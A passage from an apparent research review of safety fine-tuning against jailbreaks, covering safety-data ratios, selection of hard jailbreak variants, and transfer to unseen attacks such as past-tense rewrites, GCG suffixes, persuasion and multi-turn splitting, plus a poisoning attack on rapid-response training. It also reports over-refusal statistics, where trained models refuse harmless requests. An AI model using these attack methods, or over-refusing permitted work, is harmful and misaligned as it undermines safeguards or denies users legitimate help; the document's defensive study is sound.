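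Other projects found that much less data was enough, at least on their own tests. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* trained a Llama 3.1 model on 600 to 1,800 safety examples. The rate of unsafe answers fell from 2.75% to 1.00% with the first 1,000 and then only to 0.70%, while over-refusal stayed between 11% and 13%. In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), a quarter to a half of the available jailbreak examples usually worked about as well as all of them. *Equilibrate RLHF* needed at least 60,000 safety examples when it added them in bulk, but about 13,000 when it controlled the balance between explicit and implicit harm. These figures aren't directly comparable because the starting models and tests differ, and a rate already near 1% has little room to improve.

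Adding more safety examples can make a model less safe if their quality is poor. *DataRx* (2026) fine-tuned models on mathematics problems, which can weaken their earlier safety training, and mixed in safety data. A larger share of data from one public collection made the models less safe. A few examples from another collection greatly reduced attack success, but adding more sometimes raised it again, perhaps because the selected examples covered too few kinds of risk.

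In the WildJailbreak experiment, safety training did little damage to general ability, and most of the changes in scores are probably noise. With the full 200,000 safety examples, the win rate on AlpacaEval's everyday tasks fell from 75.9% to 74.6%. The score on MT-Bench, which tests conversations over several turns, rose from 5.84 to 6.29 out of 10, and the MMLU score barely changed. The score on grade-school mathematics fell from 35.0% to 33.0%, but in the runs with half the general data, it rose when the researchers added safety data.

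The results are less certain to carry over to current models. Llama 2 7B is a small model from 2023, but a 13-billion-parameter version trained on the full mixture produced almost the same results. The larger difference is that the researchers started from a model that had never learned to refuse. A developer who adds variants to a chat model that already refuses most of them would benefit less, with about the same risk of over-refusal.

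### Why harmless wording sets off a refusal

Over-refusal also happens without any jailbreak. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. A model that has learned to associate "kill" with refusing may decline the request.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* attributes this to training models to refuse a harmful request as a whole, even though many of its words are harmless. In one example, a user asks how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents. Training on a refusal can teach the model to refuse requests about burglary, but also requests that mention filing cabinets or ask it to explain steps.

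The researchers had GPT-4o remove the harm from each training request and keep everything else, so that the burglary became a question about legally retrieving documents from an office cabinet. They then varied the balance between harmful and harmless training data with a weight α:

L = α · (loss on harmful requests) + (1 − α) · (loss on harmless requests).

Before training, an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 8B, which others had altered to stop it refusing, refused 3.6% of the cleaned-up requests. After training with α = 1, meaning no harmless data, it refused all of them. With α = 0.2, which gives harmless examples four times the weight of harmful ones, it refused 71%. Giving harmless data more weight reduces these refusals, but not enough if that data looks nothing like the harmful requests.

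They therefore used the cleaned-up requests, paired with helpful answers, as training data. These 248 matched prompts worked far better than about 22,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a general dataset. Refusals fell from 96% to 1% on grade-school mathematics problems and from nearly 100% to 59% on a hard set of risky-sounding prompts. The model became slightly less safe, with attack success on three sets of harmful requests rising from at most 1.4% to between 2% and 8%.

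The Alpaca figures are extreme. A chat model that refuses almost all arithmetic is useless, and none of the WildJailbreak mixtures produced anything similar on XSTest. The Alpaca rates are also approximate, because refusals were detected by keywords such as "Sorry". But the advantage of matched examples fits the WildJailbreak results, where harmless look-alikes had an effect that 300,000 general examples did not. In both cases, the useful harmless examples shared the features of the harmful ones.

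The wording of the answer may also contribute to false refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) splits safety answers into a refusal statement and an explanation of why the request is a problem, and finds that the refusal statement is a significant cause of them. When thousands of examples repeat a standard sentence, a model can easily learn to associate it with superficial cues.

### Ratios in later studies

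Later mixture studies mostly vary the amount of harmless data and don't repeat the four-way comparison. Many use direct requests, so they provide more evidence about over-refusal in general than about rewritten variants.

Reasoning models seem to need harmless examples as well, but sometimes not many. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) trained models with and without 100 harmless examples. Without them, attack success was only 1.3% to 2.0%, but over-refusal was as high as 54.7%. Adding them lowered over-refusal considerably but raised attack success to between 4.0% and 7.3%.

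The share of harmless data matters, so adding refusals without adding harmless examples can make a model over-refuse. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a small Brazilian Portuguese model, describes such a case. The developers increased the harmful seed requests from 50 to 465 but kept the same number of general examples. The general share of the data fell from about 49% to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled. Restoring the proportion fixed most of the problem, but the model still refused some people who wanted to help a friend in crisis until the developers gave more weight to examples of that kind.

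The best ratio of helpful answers to refusals varies by model. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* tested several ratios on five models, aiming for at least 90% refusal of harmful requests with as few mistaken refusals as possible. Four models did best with 95% helpful answers and 5% refusals. At that ratio the fifth model, Fanar, refused only 79.0% of harmful requests, and it needed an 80/20 mixture to reach 90.0%. The researchers tried only a few ratios on some models and didn't fully equalise the amount of training, so these ratios are starting points for a search.

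*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) added between 4,000 and 20,000 general examples to a fixed set of 4,000 safety examples. More general data preserved more of the model's abilities but reduced the safety gain.

*Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) advises against mixing in safe examples. In its preference-training experiments, attacks succeeded more often against models trained on any mixture with general data than against models trained on the harmful data alone. But measuring only attack success favours models that refuse too much. The added examples were also general preference data, so the result provides little evidence about adding harmless prompts that closely resemble the harmful ones.

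Reinforcement learning makes the need for harmless prompts easy to see. Suppose the reward for refusing a harmful prompt is 1, the reward for refusing a harmless one is 0.1, and the reward for answering a harmless one well is 0.8 (all invented figures). If a share λ of the prompts is harmful, a model that always refuses earns on average

λ + 0.1(1 − λ).

With only harmful prompts (λ = 1), a model that refuses every prompt without reading it earns the maximum reward. With λ = 0.5, that model earns 0.55, while a model that distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts earns 0.9.

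Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, saw this happen in early runs with only harmful prompts. The reward quickly reached its maximum, the answers became very short, and the model refused harmless questions too. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 prompts, some from WildJailbreak, with λ set at five values from 0.1 to 0.9. More harmful prompts made the model safer, but it also refused more and reasoned less. Adding harmless prompts that sounded harmful reduced refusals while keeping the model safe. Changing the ratio had much less effect on models trained on the same mixtures with supervised fine-tuning or preference training.

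Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, trained with a harmful share near the top of that range. The company trained a separate version for safety and alignment and later merged its behaviour into the main model. The supervised data for this version included direct harmful requests, jailbreaks and harmless prompts that look harmful. Safety examples of all kinds made up 1.6% of that data. In each round, the developers searched for prompts that made the current model comply with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones, and added these to the next round's data.

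The reinforcement learning stage then used five harmful tasks for every harmless one, or λ of about 0.83. This ratio covers only the difficult tasks that remained after Reflection AI dropped those the model already handled reliably. Another developer who copied the ratio without the same filtering would risk over-refusal.

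## Choosing which rewrites to train on, and how many

A language model can write hundreds of thousands of jailbreak-style variants, but many of them add little to the training of a model that already handles them safely. Gupta and colleagues took 5,000 harmful variants from WildJailbreak and had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model with ordinary refusal training, answer each one 64 times. The model never gave a harmful answer to 2,607 of them, more than half. A developer who trained it on all 5,000 would spend most of the effort on prompts that rarely or never get a harmful answer.

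### Ranking prompts by how often they work

Gupta and colleagues score each prompt by its harmful rate. If the model answers a prompt p K times, then

hr(p) = (number of answers judged harmful) / K.

Here K is 64, and an answer counts as harmful if at least two of three classifiers label it harmful. A prompt is eligible for training if 0 < hr(p) < 1, because at a rate of 0 there is no failure to correct, and at a rate of 1 there is no safe answer to train on.

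Suppose the model answers the film-festival request harmfully 16 times out of 64, a harmful rate of 25%. The procedure picks one of the 48 safe answers at random as the target answer. It could be a refusal or a scene with no usable phishing script, because the classifiers check only for harm. Training then makes the model more likely to answer safely, which it already does 75% of the time.

The 8B model had 2,388 eligible prompts. Another five prompts got a harmful answer every time, and the procedure drops them even though they are the model's worst failures. To remedy this in later work, Gupta and colleagues suggest that a stronger model could write a safe answer and the target model could rephrase it in its own style.

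Most eligible prompts seldom work. About 31% of them succeeded at most three times in 64 tries, and only 10% succeeded at least 60% of the time. The bottom of the ranking is noisy. A prompt with a true harmful rate of 1% has a 53% chance (0.99⁶⁴) of never succeeding in 64 tries. If the classifiers wrongly flagged 1% of safe answers at random, a prompt that never works would have a 47% chance of entering the pool. Random errors matter less in the hardest half, where a prompt needs about six harmful answers to qualify. A prompt whose safe answers the classifiers consistently flag is a bigger problem, because it would rank near the top.

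The search takes a lot of computation. It generated 320,000 answers to find the 1,194 prompts in the hardest half, or about 268 answers per training example. A developer could probably save much of that by trying each prompt eight times first, then spending the remaining tries only on prompts that worked at least once. This first pass would catch 90% of the prompts that work a quarter of the time, but only 15% of those that work 2% of the time.

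### What the hardest half achieved

The researchers trained one version of the model on the hardest half of the eligible pool and another on a random half. For the mixed versions, they alternated the same harmful prompts with an equal number of harmless look-alikes that the model had answered. They trained two control versions on only ordinary harmless prompts, one for each length of training. The tests used held-out prompts from WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix.

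| Training data | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, WildGuardMix | Look-alikes refused, WildJailbreak | Look-alikes refused, WildGuardMix | Ordinary harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22.4% | 20.2% | 4.5% |
| Control, shorter run | 12.8% | 4.7% | 32.4% | 28.4% | 4.7% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 0.3% | 83.8% | 80.4% | 32.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 0.9% | 78.6% | 74.3% | 35.7% |
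| Control, longer run | 13.6% | 5.0% | 30.5% | 24.2% | 5.5% |
| Hardest half with look-alikes | 5.1% | 2.9% | 49.0% | 51.2% | 14.3% |
| Random half with look-alikes | 7.9% | 4.4% | 30.0% | 39.8% | 16.7% |

Training on only the hardest half of the rewrites stopped about four-fifths of the previously successful WildJailbreak attacks, but the model then refused most harmless prompts that looked harmful and nearly a third of ordinary harmless ones. The control models refused far fewer of both, so the harmful prompts in the training data caused most of the unnecessary refusals.

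Mixing in an equal number of look-alikes only partly fixed the over-refusal. The model trained on the hardest half with look-alikes still refused 49.0% of WildJailbreak's look-alikes, more than twice the rate before training. The same one-to-one ratio worked much better in the WildJailbreak experiment, which used far more data and started from a base model. The model here already refused more than a fifth of look-alikes before training.

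When the training data included harmless look-alikes, choosing the hardest prompts instead of random ones made the model safer but also made it refuse more harmless requests. On 1,000 harmful variants and 1,000 look-alikes from WildJailbreak, a model trained on the hardest half would give 28 fewer harmful answers and wrongly refuse 190 more look-alikes than one trained on a random half. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the easier prompts in the random half may teach the model a finer distinction between harmful requests and harmless ones in the same form, but they didn't test this.

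The safety gain is also less certain than it appears from the WildJailbreak column. On WildGuardMix, training on the hardest half with look-alikes lowered attack success only from 3.2% to 2.9%, and training on the random half raised it to 4.4%. These figures contradict Gupta and colleagues' claim that mixed training kept attack success well below the starting rate on all their safety tests.

Results were similar for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, but with a larger safety gain. Training on the hardest half of the rewrites and look-alikes reduced attack success on WildJailbreak from 20.1% to 3.4% and raised refusals of look-alikes from 14.3% to 66.2%. With the random half and look-alikes, attack success fell to 6.8% and refusals of look-alikes rose to 52.4%.

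The hardest-half version was trained on its prompts in order from hardest to easiest, while the random version's prompts were shuffled, so the order may explain some of the difference between them. The experiment also doesn't measure how much a developer gains by discarding the 2,607 prompts that never worked, because both versions used only prompts from the eligible pool. Measuring that would require a version trained on a random sample of all 5,000 prompts.

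### Finding failures from the model's internal signals

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, rank prompts using a reasoning model's internal activations. They train a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from the activations at a given token how likely the model is to refuse. In several poorly aligned models, the estimated probability of refusal stayed high while the model reasoned about a harmful request, then dropped sharply in the last few tokens before the answer.

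Their score for a training example is the size of the drop,

MS = I − I′,

where I is the probe's highest reading during the reasoning and I′ is its reading at the end. A prompt that goes from 0.9 to 0.2 scores 0.7. Large scores should pick out requests that the model recognises as harmful but answers anyway, and the researchers expected these to need the least retraining.

They selected 700 of 40,000 WildJailbreak examples this way and trained two small reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Attack success on disguised WildJailbreak requests fell from 38.0% to 6.0% on the 7B model and from 19.0% to 6.0% on the 8B model. Training on the full set lowered it to 1.0% and 2.0%, respectively. The 700 examples therefore achieved most of the reduction but left three to six times as many successful attacks as the full set. Training on them also reduced general knowledge less, as MMLU-Pro scores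 fell by a point or less, compared with 2.0 to 2.5 points after full training.

It is unclear how much of this comes from the selection, because Yin and colleagues didn't train on 700 random examples for comparison. A small random set might have done nearly as well, since the first 2,000 examples produced most of the improvement in the WildJailbreak scaling runs. Yin and colleagues also didn't measure over-refusal, which was the main drawback of choosing hard examples in the Llama experiments. The method requires access to the model's activations, so an outside developer can't use it on a closed model.

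### When a successful attack is a poor example

Both methods are based on the assumption that the model's failures make the best examples. In *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a version of that assumption on whole families of attack. They ranked ten families by how often each jailbroke Llama-3-8B, then by how well examples from that family protected the model. They used the examples for in-context defence, in which the developer adds refused jailbreaks to the prompt without changing the model's weights.

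The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.215, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Role play never broke the undefended model, yet it ranked second for protection. Suffixes found by automatic search broke the model most often, 62% of the time, but ranked seventh for protection. The ranks exaggerate this contrast, since role play scored 0.890 and suffixes 0.846 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ten families are also too few to estimate the correlation precisely. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about discarding every prompt that a model already handles safely. The same ranking might not hold for fine-tuning, because an example in the prompt works differently from a training example.

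The usefulness of an attack family also depends on which others are already in the set. To account for this, Zhou and colleagues use the Shapley value from game theory, which is the gain in safety from adding a family, averaged over every order in which the families could be added.

Suppose the score is 0 with no examples, 0.60 with family A alone, 0.50 with family B alone, and 0.65 with both. A adds 0.60 if it comes first and 0.15 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.375. B's is (0.50 + 0.05)/2 = 0.275. Both families are strong alone, but their benefits largely overlap, so a developer with room for two families might do better to replace B with one that is weaker alone but covers something new.

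The researchers found this kind of effect when they chose families for Ministral-3-8B, again with examples in the prompt. They weighted the score 80% on resisting attacks and 20% on answering harmless prompts. The two families with the highest attack success scored 0.572 as a pair, slightly below the 0.618 average of five random pairs, while the best pair they found scored 0.854. Choosing by attack success worked much better when they picked four families, scoring 0.861 compared with 0.940 for the best set they found.

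On Qwen2.5-7B, Zhou and colleagues could predict the usefulness of an untested set fairly well after measuring about 150 of the 1,024 possible combinations of ten families. Each measurement required fine-tuning and testing the model again, so choosing a fine-tuning set this way would take a lot of compute.

### Covering different directions in the model

Comparing the prompts' activations before any training can avoid overlap with less compute. Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, collected 1,494 jailbreak prompts from 32 papers and ran them through Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, an old model with weak safety training. They recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt, partway through the network. Prompts with quite different wording often had similar activations. For example, a role play and a fake research project could affect the model in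 much the same way.

The evidence for this overlap is a two-dimensional plot, which can make distant points look close by leaving out the directions that separate them. For the selection, Kang and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the prompts vary most, and kept 25 directions that account for 73% of the variation. Each prompt i then has a position zᵢ described by 25 numbers.

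The next step chooses prompts that are far apart. If S is the set chosen so far, the next prompt is the one that maximises

min over j in S of ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖,

which is its distance from the nearest prompt already chosen. Take four prompts on a single line, with a role play at 0, a screenplay at 0.2, a translation at 3 and a cipher at 5. Starting from the role play, the method picks the cipher, which is farthest away. The translation is now 2 from its nearest chosen neighbour and the screenplay only 0.2, so the translation comes next. Random choice could easily have taken the role play and the screenplay and learned little from the second.

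Kang and colleagues trained the model on 50 to 100 jailbreak prompts paired with stock refusals, plus two harmless prompts for each harmful one. They then counted explicit refusals on 2,000 WildJailbreak queries and 2,000 from another set, in which each prompt combines several tactics.

| Jailbreak prompts in training | WildJailbreak: spread-out choice | WildJailbreak: random choice | Combined tactics: spread-out choice | Combined tactics: random choice |
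|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 141 | 125 | 174 | 169 |
| 60 | 388 | 376 | 382 | 363 |
| 70 | 402 | 379 | 540 | 515 |
| 80 | 437 | 402 | 690 | 660 |
| 90 | 452 | 437 | 824 | 795 |
| 100 | 498 | 461 | 940 | 905 |

The spread-out choice did better in all twelve comparisons, but never by more than 37 refusals in 2,000, or 1.9 percentage points. Adding a few more random prompts often helped as much. On the combined-tactics queries, going from 90 to 100 random prompts added 110 refusals, about three times the gain from better selection at either size. With a different random draw, some of the smaller gaps might disappear.

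The abstract contrasts this method with selection for textual diversity, but the safety experiment compares it only with random choice. The closest test was on mathematics data, where groups of examples with similar text embeddings (numerical summaries of the text) trained a model no better than random examples did. That test doesn't show how a varied set of jailbreak wordings would have compared with this method. Kang and colleagues didn't report over-refusal. Spreading out the harmful examples could plausibly increase or reduce it, depending on whether the harmless examples cover the same directions.

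### Many variants of one observed jailbreak

Selection helps when a developer has too many candidates, but a newly discovered jailbreak may provide only one. In 2024, Peng and colleagues measured how much their generated variants help in that case. They observed one successful example of each attack strategy, then fine-tuned the classifier Llama-Guard-2-8B as an input filter.

Attacks produced a harmful answer 12% of the time on average when the training data included no generated variants, and about 1.3% of the time when it included up to 1,000 per strategy. These averages cover the observed strategies and altered versions of them. For runs with fewer variants, the researchers repeated the available examples to keep the dataset the same size, so the improvement came from having more distinct examples rather than from longer training.

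More variants helped some defences more than others. They only halved attack success rates for two simpler filters, one using text patterns and one using text embeddings. The choice of generating model mattered less than the number of variants. The generators ranged from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, and going from the weakest to the strongest cut attack success by about 40% for the fine-tuned classifier, though not steadily, and made little difference to the other defences.

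The advantage of varied examples over repeated ones probably carries over to refusal training, since a model that sees the same prompt hundreds of times can learn its wording, but the improvement may not be the same size. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier that gives each prompt a score, then adjusted the cutoff to block about as many harmless prompts as before. A chat model's refusals have no such cutoff to adjust. Retraining a separate classifier also doesn't affect the chat model's other abilities.

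A developer who used these variants for refusal training would also need harmless requests written in the same style. Peng and colleagues measured mistaken refusals only on ordinary WildChat conversations, so their results don't show how often a model would refuse those harmless requests.

Later work mostly focuses on classifiers or avoids training altogether. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) found that a fixed jailbreak classifier eventually becomes ineffective as attacks change. The attacks change fairly slowly, so regular updates can keep up with most of the changes. *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (2025) instead stores safety examples and adds relevant ones to the prompt. Four examples cut average attack success to below 10% across three model families. This method could protect a model while the developer prepares a training run.

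Generating variants automatically also lets attackers influence the training data. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses the rapid-response approach in its safeguards. It shows that an attacker can submit jailbreaks that make the generating model produce misleading training examples, so developers need to check the generated variants as well as the original jailbreak.

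### When more examples stop helping

*Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* gives the clearest evidence on how many examples are enough when a model is trained only on prompts it answered unsafely. The researchers combined 2,949 harmful requests with 20 styles of attack and, for each of four chat models, kept the training prompts that the model answered unsafely. This left 2,153 to 6,410 examples per model. They then used preference training, with a safe answer from another model as the preferred answer and the target model's own unsafe answer as the rejected one.

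Most of the safety gain came from the first 2,000 examples, except in Qwen-2.5-7B, which kept improving steadily as the data grew. The researchers also varied the number of attack styles from 1 to 12 and found that the amount of data mattered more than the number of styles, even though they tested on styles outside the training set. This result fits poorly with the idea that coverage matters most, but most of their styles were fixed templates, and a dozen templates offer much less variety than hundreds of tactics in changing combinations.

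The number of examples needed may also depend on the attack. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* found that training on a fraction of the jailbreak examples usually worked as well as training on all of them, but results were less stable against stronger attacks such as persuasion.

Over-refusal limited how much data was useful for some models. Llama-3.1-70B began refusing many more harmless prompts after about 2,000 examples, and with nearly 4,000 it refused over 20% of the prompts in OR-Bench. With 50,000 examples, Llama-3.1-8B refused up to 35% of the main OR-Bench set and 70% of its hardest prompts. Qwen-2.5-72B's refusal rate stayed stable even with 100,000. The sets of 10,000 or more included prompts that the researchers hadn't checked against the target model, so these results don't show the effect of training on 50,000 prompts known to make the model fail.

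In both Llama models, most of the safety gain came before the jump in refusals. A developer who measures both rates at intervals during training can stop after most of the gain but before the jump.

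## Whether the protection extends to attacks outside the training set

The model trained on the full WildJailbreak mixture gave harmful answers to 1.7% of held-out variants but to 14.0% of human-written DAN prompts. Both sets were new to the model, so either could be called "unseen attacks", but the DAN prompts were much less like its training data. Comparing studies of this kind therefore requires checking how the test prompts in each differed from the training data.

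### Four tests of transfer

A jailbreak prompt combines a harmful request with one or more tactics. The request, a tactic or the combination can be new to the model, and an attacker can also choose the prompt after seeing how the model responds. Success would show something different in each case:

| Test | What is new | What success would show |
|---|---|---|
| New requests | Only the harmful request | The model has learned to refuse a kind of disguise, not a list of requests |
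| New combinations | The way known tactics appear together | The model doesn't depend on having seen a particular mixture |
| New families | At least one whole type of disguise | Refusal depends at least partly on what the prompt asks for |
| Adaptive attacks | Whatever the attacker finds by studying the model | The remaining gaps are hard to find with that amount of effort |

Suppose the training data includes a phishing request disguised as a screenplay and a burglary request that claims official permission, but no encoded text. A blackmail request disguised as a screenplay would test a new request with a familiar technique. Adding a claim of official permission to that screenplay would also test a new combination of techniques. An encoded request would test a new family of attacks. An adaptive attacker might start with any of these and revise it until it worked.

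Adaptive attacks also measure a different quantity. Let harm(x) equal 1 if the model gives a harmful answer to prompt x and 0 if it does not. A static test on a fixed set D reports

average over x in D of harm(x).

An adaptive test reports

average over requests g of [max over x in X(g) of harm(x)],

where X(g) is the set of prompts that the attacker can find for request g within a given budget. If a model refuses 99 of every 100 disguises for each request, its static attack success rate is 1%. An attacker who can find the remaining disguise each time succeeds on 100% of the requests.

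Each of these results also has to be read alongside an over-refusal rate.

### New requests in a known form

The 2024 past-tense study includes a clear test of new requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite harmful requests as questions about how people did the same thing in the past. They allowed 20 rewrites per request and counted an attack as successful if any worked. The attack succeeded against GPT-3.5 Turbo itself on 74% of requests, none of which had worked when asked directly.

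They then fine-tuned that model on 394 past-tense rewrites of 50 requests, each paired with the same one-line refusal, and tested it on 50 other requests. They kept the number of refusals fixed and varied the number of ordinary conversations in the mix. The conversation counts below are calculated from the stated percentages.

| Refusals as a share of the data | Ordinary conversations | Attack success, past tense | Over-refusal |
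|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | none | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | about 19,300 | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | about 7,500 | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | about 3,500 | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | about 900 | 0% | 61% |

At a 5% share, none of the 20 rewrites worked on any of the 50 test requests. The model had therefore learned to refuse past-tense requests on subjects outside its training set. But it also refused 22% of 100 harmless requests on similar topics. The 2% mix was a better compromise, and it beat Llama-3 8B, which had 27% attack success and 19% over-refusal, on both measures.

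The training data paired every past-tense rewrite with a refusal, and the researchers didn't describe adding any harmless questions about the past. A model could fit that data by becoming more likely to refuse any question about history. The over-refusal test doesn't establish whether this happened, because its questions matched the harmful requests in topic but not in tense. Harmless past-tense questions would be the obvious addition to both the training data and the test.

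The experiment also covers only past-tense rewrites. Future-tense rewrites had succeeded on 25% of requests against the original GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the researchers didn't report whether training on past-tense requests made the model refuse future-tense ones too.

### New combinations of known tactics

The WildJailbreak experiment incidentally tested new combinations, because its rewriting procedure allows so many that most held-out variants probably use one the model never saw in training. The low attack success rate on those variants is good evidence that training on some combinations protects against others, although the variants also share the style of the training data.

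Kang and colleagues provide a second test with much less training data. Their combined-tactics queries come from *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas et al., 2025), which treats jailbreaks as combinations of reusable skills. Doubling the training set from 50 to 100 jailbreak prompts increased Mistral-7B's refusals of these queries more than fivefold.

Refusals of WildJailbreak queries rose less, by a factor of about three and a half. The training prompts came from published attack papers and may resemble the combined-tactics queries more closely than they resemble rewrites based on chat logs. Even with 100 prompts, the model explicitly refused fewer than half of the combined-tactics queries. That count includes only answers that the judge scored as outright refusals, so some of the other answers may also have been harmless.

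Neither study holds out chosen combinations of tactics while still including every tactic in them in training. That design would show more clearly whether a model can handle, for example, a role and a false authorisation together after seeing each only with other tactics.

### Whole families left out of training

Training a model against one family of attacks can leave it open to another. R2D2 is an open model trained to resist GCG, an attack that searches for strings of characters to add to a request so that a model will comply. Andriushchenko and Flammarion got R2D2 to answer 98% of requests by rewriting them in the past tense. The evidence is imperfect because R2D2 already answered 23% of the requests when asked directly, and they didn't test the model it was built from.

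Their comparison of two OpenAI models is more informative. According to one judge, past-tense rewrites and GCG strings prepared on another model each succeeded on 47% of requests against GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the newer GPT-4o, the GCG strings succeeded on only 1%, while the past-tense rewrites succeeded on 65%. OpenAI had apparently defended GPT-4o against the known attack but not against the simple rewording.

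The researchers suggest that refusals carry over poorly between tenses because models represent past and present events differently. Languages, by contrast, often share internal representations, which would help refusals learned in English carry over to other languages. This is only a hypothesis, and Olmo-3.1-32B's answers to translated HarmBench requests showed that refusals don't always carry over between languages either.

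In *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on all 262,000 WildJailbreak examples as a baseline for their own method. They then tested the models against several published attack methods, using Llama Guard 3 to judge the responses. The table converts their results into attack success rates.

| Attack | How it works | Llama: before | Llama: after | Qwen: before | Qwen: after |
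|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | Puts the request inside nested stories | 47.6% | 1.6% | 62.9% | 4.8% |
| GPTFuzzer | Varies human-written templates | 86.3% | 5.8% | 80.8% | 1.0% |
| PAP | Uses persuasion and personas | 35.1% | 24.0% | 61.3% | 31.3% |
| ReNeLLM | Rewrites the request and nests it in a scenario | 33.9% | 32.3% | 91.4% | 45.0% |
| TAP | Searches a tree of possible prompts | 57.5% | 39.6% | 83.1% | 59.4% |
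| PAIR | Revises the prompt after each reply | 73.8% | 67.1% | 89.1% | 72.2% |

The training nearly eliminated two of the attacks and barely affected others. Both rely on devices that are common in WildJailbreak, such as fictional settings and familiar jailbreak templates. The training data included most of the disguises these two methods use, although it didn't include the methods by name. But PAP and ReNeLLM also overlap with WildJailbreak's tactics, so training on a similar tactic doesn't guarantee protection.

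Over-refusal rose slightly, from 6.7% to 7.7% for Llama and from 7.1% to 8.3% for Qwen, averaged over three sets of harmless prompts. But the comparison may underestimate WildJailbreak, because Cao and colleagues used the same training settings for it as for their own method, and other settings might have suited it better.

### When plain requests are enough

Other studies find strong transfer without any rewrites in the training data. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that selects and rescales some of a model's attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information between tokens. The researchers trained it on one kind of harmful example at a time:

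| Harmful training examples | Attacks rejected, on average | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests only | 96.4% | 10.3% |
| Human-written jailbreaks only | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| GCG attacks only | 97.2% | 11.4% |
| All three | 96.6% | 10.1% |

Plain requests alone worked about as well as all three types together. The averages probably include attacks of the type used in training, which makes the transfer look somewhat better than it was. Still, a defence that failed completely against one family of attacks could hardly have reached such a high average in all four runs.

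This seems to contradict the WildJailbreak experiment, in which training only on direct prompts left a 57.5% attack success rate on disguised ones. But the methods are very different. WildJailbreak trained a base model to refuse from scratch. If a chat model can already detect harm inside a disguise but often complies anyway, rescaling a few components might make it refuse. The AttentionSwitch results therefore don't show that ordinary fine-tuning on plain requests would transfer equally well.

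Protection may also transfer better in reasoning models. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) trained one to reason about safety using only undisguised malicious prompts. The model became much more resistant to past-tense rewrites, prefilled openings and an adaptive attack, but its resistance to WildJailbreak prompts improved less. A reasoning model may recognize a harmful request more easily when only the tense has changed than when the request is combined with a role, a story and a required format.

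In 2024, reasoning alone didn't reliably stop past-tense attacks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion jailbroke OpenAI's o1-mini on 84% of requests and o1-preview on 78%, again with 20 past-tense rewrites. In the successful cases, the model's reasoning summary often included a note that the request might be harmful, but the model answered anyway because the question was historical. The success rates somewhat overstate the danger, because many of the answers were too general to be very useful to an attacker.

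### Transfer in malicious coding requests

MoCHA, the dataset of malicious programming requests, tests a more limited kind of transfer. Zhou and colleagues excluded one category, logic bombs, from training. These are programs that stay inactive until a date or event triggers them. They fine-tuned nine open models, with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, on about 10,000 MoCHA examples and 10,000 ordinary coding tasks.

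Averaged over the nine models, the share of malicious prompts refused rose from 27.5% to 55.2% on a general test set and from 17.1% to 40.0% on logic bombs, a category omitted from training. Most of the gain therefore carried over to the omitted category (23 percentage points, compared with 28 on the general set). But the logic-bomb prompts came from the same pipeline as the training prompts and used the same 17 jailbreak strategies, so the result mainly shows how the models handle a new kind of harmful request, not new jailbreak strategies.

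The researchers also tested the models on malicious coding prompts from four outside datasets. They report an average improvement of 19.7 percentage points, but their figures for the individual models give 15.3. Their number appears to come from dividing the total gain by seven models instead of nine. The corrected gains vary widely between datasets:

| Outside dataset | Refused before training | Refused after training | Gain in points |
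|---|---|---|---|
| RMCBench | 29.8% | 51.6% | 21.8 |
| MaliciousGPT | 58.5% | 83.7% | 25.2 |
| AdvBench | 98.4% | 100% | 1.6 |
| HarmBench | 78.3% | 90.9% | 12.6 |

The prompts from other sources are mostly simple and built from templates, which made them easier than MoCHA's own. Training on disguised requests also improved refusal of these plainer ones. The results provide little evidence about unfamiliar disguises. Scores on ordinary programming problems fell by only about one point on average, but that doesn't show whether the models also began to refuse legitimate questions about computer security.

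Before fine-tuning, the models refused malicious tasks much less often when a conversation split the task into steps. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's refusal rate was 54 points lower on these conversations than on single messages, and GPT-4o's was 45 points lower. Zhou and colleagues report the fine-tuning results for both formats combined. They also give examples in which a fine-tuned model helped with harmless early steps and refused once the malicious purpose was clear.

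The training data contained thousands of such conversations, so even a large improvement on them wouldn't show transfer to a new format. The researchers also wrote all the turns in advance, whereas a real attacker could change the next question after a refusal.

### The same meaning in an unfamiliar form

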